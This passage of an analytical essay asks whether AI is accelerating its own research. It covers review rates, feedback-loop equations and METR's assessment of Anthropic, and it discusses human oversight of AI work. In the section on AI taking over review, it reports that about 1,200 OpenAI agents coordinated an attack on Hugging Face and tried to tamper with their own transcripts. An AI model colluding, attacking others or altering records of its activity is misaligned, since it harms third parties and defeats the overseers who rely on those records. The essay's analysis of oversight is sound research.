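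Quality showed no sharp decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

He and colleagues caution that none of these measures would detect slow damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence because the company had changed how it approved code. AstraZeneca's high phase I success rate was similarly misleading because passing had become easier.

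Some organisations have reduced human review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share held steady. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. By the end of the study period, 17% of these organisations' pull requests showed traces of AI, compared with about 90% at He and colleagues' company, so most of the organisations may not yet have faced the same pressure on reviewers.

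### What people still do at AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures of how much their research still depends on people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks they completed. This figure leaves out failed tasks. If, for example, agents completed 60% of all such tasks and needed help with 55% of those, they would have completed 27% of all the tasks unaided.

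Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Anthropic staff, report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may misjudge how much people contributed.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies a limited speedup. If Claude's share took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work. Supervision would reduce that gain, and so would task length if Claude leads many short tasks while people do the long ones. The two companies' figures measure different things, so they can't show which company depends less on people.

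### Whether AI can take over reviewing too

One view is that human review will remain the bottleneck after AI has taken over most other work. People can't read code much faster than they used to, and Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose expertise as they do less of the research themselves. Chan and colleagues add that using AI reliably for oversight is still an unsolved problem, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. In one incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. A reviewer who relies on such transcripts could miss the behaviour that most needs attention.

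The opposite view is that AI will take over review as it took over coding. At the company described by He and colleagues, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were within months of the mandate. Chan and colleagues think AI research could accelerate rapidly despite hard-to-automate tasks if automation advances quickly enough, though they call the evidence indirect and say nobody knows which tasks will stay hard.

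The evidence so far shows that AI can review a large volume of work, but not that its reviews are good enough to replace human ones. Ding and colleagues found nine research systems that ran in a closed loop without human direction. Only one system, which predated language model agents, used an independently validated check inside the loop. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model whose work it checks.

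People may not need to review everything, however. Suppose AI approves a large number of changes and people carefully check a random sample of n. If they find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the true share of faulty changes is below about

3/n

because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Checking 300 changes can therefore establish that fewer than about 1% are faulty, whether AI approved 10,000 or a million, provided that the reviewers recognise a fault when they see one.

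Sampling works much less well for rare but serious faults. To show that fewer than one change in 10,000 disables a safety control, people would have to check about 30,000 changes and find none that do. A laboratory would do better to identify the code and experiments where a single mistake could be disastrous and have people review all of them. It could also follow AstraZeneca and start fewer projects, which would leave reviewers more time for each one.

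## A research product that speeds up its own research

A language model can write code, plan experiments and review results for the team building its successor. An antiviral such as nirmatrelvir can earn money for more research, as a language model can, but it can't help chemists design the next antiviral. Progress in machine learning could therefore speed itself up, provided that each improvement speeds researchers up by more than the loss of easy ideas slows them down.

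### When progress feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues turned this feedback into equations. In them, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given capability, so a method that halves the computation doubles A. Ȧ is the rate at which A rises, and C is the capability of the resulting AI systems.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

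Greater efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It can make new methods easier to find, or harder if the obvious ones have gone, and the elasticity ε(Ȧ,A) measures this direct effect. It also gives researchers more capable AI from the same chips, which then helps them find further improvements. The strength of this second path is the product of its two elasticities. With the number of researchers and chips fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

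ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of efficiency is Ȧ/A. Suppose the direct effect is 0.2 and the path through AI adds 0.6, for a total of 0.8. Doubling A then multiplies Ȧ by 2^0.8, or 1.74, so the growth rate falls to 87% of its earlier value. If better AI raises the 0.6 to 0.9, the total is 1.1. Doubling A then multiplies Ȧ by 2.14, and the growth rate rises by 7%.

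New drugs do almost nothing to speed up drug research, so only the direct effect could sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues report that this effect is well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experimental compute and AI labour into a single quantity, research effort (R). The condition becomes

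return to research × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming both tripled each year, the return is 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. A model's score rises by about 4.5 points when its training compute doubles, so one point corresponds to roughly 15% more efficiency.

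With a return of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual figure appears to be lower than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), while 15% a point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

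Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% a point. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains. Staff productivity is also only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, a fourfold gain in staff productivity multiplies research effort by 1.59, or 3% a point.

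The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The table shows the threshold recalculated with other estimates of efficiency growth that they cite, still assuming, as they do, that research effort triples each year.

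| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, the main estimate | 15% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

On the last estimate, a 9% return would already be enough. But that estimate is more recent than the main one, and research effort may also have grown faster in the meantime, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

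The calculation also assumes that better algorithms can replace chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, while raising T to 100 increases capability to 1,000. In this case, better algorithms would not help until the company bought more chips. However, past research may have favoured methods that need large training runs because chips were becoming plentiful, and researchers with a fixed supply might find methods that suit smaller runs.

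### Why an acceleration can stall

AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then makes the second part ten times more efficient and leaves the first unchanged, A rises to 0.91, a 1.82-fold gain. A further tenfold gain in A₂ would raise A by only another 9%, and no improvement in A₂ could raise A to more than twice its starting value.

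The bottleneck here moves within the feedback loop. At the start, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, it raises A by only 0.09%, so the feedback through AI is less than a fifth as strong. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI, or the researchers it has freed from other work, can improve the first part too. Several spurts in a row could look much like continuous acceleration.

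Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a measures how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and use in the next model, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The capacity for human review can therefore determine whether gains grow or fade. If a/σ is 1.6 but reviewers can handle only half of what AI produces, R_AI is 0.8 and the gains fade.

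In Burtsev's main example, σ has doubled by the time researchers are halfway to the limit of their current approach, and has grown fivefold by the time they are 80% of the way there. If nothing else changed, an R_AI that started at 2.5 would fall to 1.25 at the halfway point and to 0.5 at 80%. A new approach could move the limit and start another period of growth.

Laboratories can also pass the threshold together when none passes it alone, and measurements at a single laboratory could miss this. For example, if two laboratories each have a value of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from what they learn from each other, their combined value is 1.1.

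The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. However much research a laboratory does, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI in each cycle. With an R_AI of 1.5 and a new model every four months, the limit is about 3.4-fold a year. If drugs had the same feedback, a 12-year development cycle would limit growth to about 3% a year.

### Cheap checks and narrow capabilities

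AI should help first where researchers can check its work cheaply. Suppose an idea costs $100 to develop and code, and AI makes that work ten times cheaper. If testing the idea costs $10, the total falls from $110 to $20, but if testing costs $10,000, the total falls by less than 1%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in making models cheaper to run than in designing new architectures, whose advantages may appear only in large training runs.

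Checks that are easy to run also help AI learn. Chan and colleagues point out that developers have recently improved models in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning on answers that software can grade.

Faster gains on easily checked tasks could produce an acceleration that hardly affects anyone outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful across the economy. Only narrow capability is part of the feedback condition. A company's models could therefore improve faster and faster at optimising training code while improving at messier work no faster than before.

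The search for antibiotics had a similar split. Companies mastered the narrow skill of blocking isolated bacterial proteins but got almost no new drugs from it. But drug discovery lacks machine learning's feedback loop, because a molecule that binds better does not help chemists find the next one. In machine learning, a system could keep using a narrow skill to improve that same skill for some time before anyone noticed that the broader skills had fallen behind.

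Progress on a narrow problem can also help with other problems. An AI system searching for better benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful in many kinds of work. A molecule that binds tightly to the wrong target offers no comparable route to a useful drug.

The split makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an index of benchmark scores mostly covers tasks that are easy to mark. The index could rise quickly even if progress were accelerating only on those tasks. TasteVal's results are mixed even there: models' compute efficiency has been doubling every three months, but the quality of their final results shows no acceleration.

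### How ideas run out in the two fields

A new drug has to be better than the good drugs already available, which is one cause of Eroom's law. A second drug for stomach acid, for example, does little for patients whom the first already treats well. Training methods are easier to combine. If one method halves the computing a model needs and an unrelated one saves a third of what remains, using both leaves a third of the original amount. But the savings can overlap if both methods correct the same fault.

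The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The effort behind such efficiency gains has also grown quickly. Staff numbers at leading AI companies recently rose two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Ideas may therefore be getting harder to find even though progress is fast.

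Chan and colleagues describe the balance with the equation

growth rate of A = c·E^λ / A^β

where E is effective research labour, λ is the return to more labour, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. With β = 1 and no growth in labour, the growth rate would fall to a third by the time efficiency had tripled. If AI did all the research, however, more efficient AI would mean more researchers on the same chips. E would then rise in proportion to A, and progress would accelerate if r = λ/β were above 1.

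The estimates of r they cite for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the underlying estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But if λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and progress would keep slowing even though AI did all the research.

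The data don't rule out the slower outcome. Two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, including one that runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also come from years when chips were becoming much more plentiful, so some gains attributed to better ideas may have depended on more computing. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which biases them in the opposite direction. The forecast of tenfold acceleration also assumes that neither computing nor data runs short.

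One experiment suggests that agents use up easy ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe agents working on the training-speed contest that produced the Muon optimiser. Human contributors estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 per 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on intensively, so it may not apply to newer problems.

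### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The best public evidence of an acceleration comes from Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In a public report in August, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

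Outside researchers at METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

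The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The acceleration is therefore better established than its size.

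METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's finding that progress is roughly twice as fast can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

Staff estimates are much higher. Employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They may be overestimating, but a large gain for each person could also shrink to a modest gain for the company. If labour has a weight of one third, a 12-fold increase in labour raises research effort 2.3-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 1, but only 1.4-fold when it is 0.5. Both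 results are within METR's range, so we can't tell from them which elasticity is right.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But if Anthropic spent much more on experiments or on running AI researchers, part of the speedup would depend on continued spending.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead, but thezvi notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether this is a temporary spurt. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid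 Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

Researchers also disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR's assessment, judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration but were probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a separate estimate.

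A confirmed doubling of speed would not prove that the feedback condition holds. Burtsev shows that money and staff can produce fast progress while R_AI stays below 1, and that R_AI can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates. A better test would measure, over several successive models, how much each one raises research productivity per point of capability and how much the company spends on people, experiments and AI labour. If the productivity gain per point keeps rising while spending grows no faster than before, a self-sustaining acceleration becomes more likely. If the gain per point falls once AI has improved the parts of training that are easy to check, the doubling was probably temporary.
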